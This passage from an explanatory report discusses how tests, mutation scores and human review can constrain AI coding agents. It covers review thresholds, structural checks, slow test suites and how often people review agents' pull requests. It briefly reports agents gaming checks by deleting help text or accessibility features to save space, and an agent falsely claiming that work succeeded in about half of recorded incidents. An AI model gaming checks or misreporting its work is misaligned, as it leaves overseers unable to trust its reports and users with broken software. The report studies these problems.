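| Repair flaky tests | No effect | No effect |
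| Dispute | Nothing to dispute | The owner would reject a dispute |

With the original tests, only a held-out test of an uneven bill or an attentive reviewer would stop the edit. Adding one more test lets the ban on newly failing tests stop it immediately. The other rules mostly keep that test in place and make sure that CI actually ran it.

### Matching freedom to the strength of the suite

A team could let an agent edit freely where the tests catch planted faults, and restrict its edits where those faults survive. The team could set these limits using the same mutation run that finds gaps before an edit. This proposal is an inference from the results on coverage, mutation and repeated edits, and no experiment has tested it.

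Suppose an edit breaks something with probability p, the tests catch a share c of the breaks, and a reviewer catches a share h of the rest. The chance of a silent break is then p(1 − c)(1 − h). If 5% of edits break something and the team will accept a silent break in one edit out of 200, c determines how good the review must be:

| Breaks the tests catch | Remaining breaks a reviewer must catch | What the agent could do |
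|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | Restructure the code and merge once CI passes, with occasional human review |
| 60% | 75% | Make limited edits, with a person reading every changed function whose mutants survived |
| 20% | 87.5% | Write tests first, or make small edits that a person reads line by line |

The numbers are invented, and a team handling payments would want stricter ones. The reviewer should be a person, since models judging finished code did little better than chance. Few people would catch 87.5% of the faults in a long change, so in badly tested code, keeping edits small or adding tests makes more sense than relying on review.

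The share of mutants caught is only a rough guide to c. The *Compound Maintainer Gates* proposal would require new tests to catch at least 75% of mutants, but scores depend heavily on the kind of mutant. Reading the surviving mutants around each edit would be safer than applying one threshold everywhere. Changes that affect security, speed or design need human review even when the tests catch every mutant.

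### Do binding tests preserve bad behaviour and design?

*Test Coverage Won't Save You*, an essay by Forestwalk, a software company that uses coding agents, argues that tests mainly check that code does what it did before. If a project contains three ways of fetching data, agents will copy all three and write tests around each. High coverage then makes the duplication harder to remove. There is already evidence that tests can make faulty behaviour harder to remove too, since tests that enforced faults seldom disappeared during ordinary development.

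One way to constrain an agent's edits is to test what users can observe and leave the internal design free. Bun's suite could constrain the agents even when the programming language changed, because it tested the program from outside. A test that checks whether `split_bill` calls `divmod` would reject a correct rewrite that didn't use `divmod`. Labelling recorded answers and providing a way to dispute them help when the behaviour was wrong from the start.

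Forestwalk also checks structure directly. One check fails if the code sent to users' browsers grows by more than 5 KiB, and another blocks a pattern of calls that could freeze a live meeting. Agents gamed these checks too, for example by deleting help text or accessibility features to save space, so the company expanded the failure message to advise agents on what not to sacrifice. Every night, a model looks for tests that protect designs the team has since rejected. Forestwalk gives no figures on how well these measures work, and says the checks miss things and still need human judgment.

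### Do slow suites discourage testing?

If the full suite takes 20 minutes and an agent runs it after each of 12 small edits, the agent waits four hours. It may then test less often or run out of time. Agents can make this worse by writing more tests than they need. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude Code wrote about five times as many tests as Codex to reach comparable coverage.

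Running only the most relevant tests after each edit solves most of this problem. If those tests take one minute, the same agent spends 12 minutes on them and 20 on one full run before merging. Carlini's agents did something similar, running fast samples of the compiler's tests. However, a regression that the selected tests miss will show up later, when more edits may depend on it.

Large projects may also be unable to run the full suite for every change. Even with 14,000 machines, Chromium's CI sometimes tests several changes in one build. If that build fails, someone has to find out which change caused the failure. A team that batches changes this way loses some of the protection of testing each exact version.

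### Will people stop reading the code?

A team that trusts its tests may review less. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents received no review. That figure alone overstates the difference between agents and people, because in repositories with pull requests from both, 71% of the agents' pull requests received a review, compared with 65% of the human ones.

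People were the only reviewers on 8% of the reviewed agent pull requests, compared with 25% of the reviewed human ones. Including reviews shared with agents, people helped review about 30% of all pull requests in each group. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were commands to an agent, such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human work. The data don't show whether good tests cause people to read less.

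However, some evidence suggests that when people do review agents' work, it can take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

Binding tests could help reviewers focus on the authoritative tests, the functions whose mutants survive, and the design of the change, and spend less time confirming results that CI has already checked. Someone also has to use the program. Meiklejohn added 52 automated safeguards in two weeks, yet the agent still falsely claimed that something worked in about half of each week's recorded incidents. After one redesign, 543 end-to-end tests passed, but the top of the page was a solid black rectangle and visitors couldn't click the cards below it.
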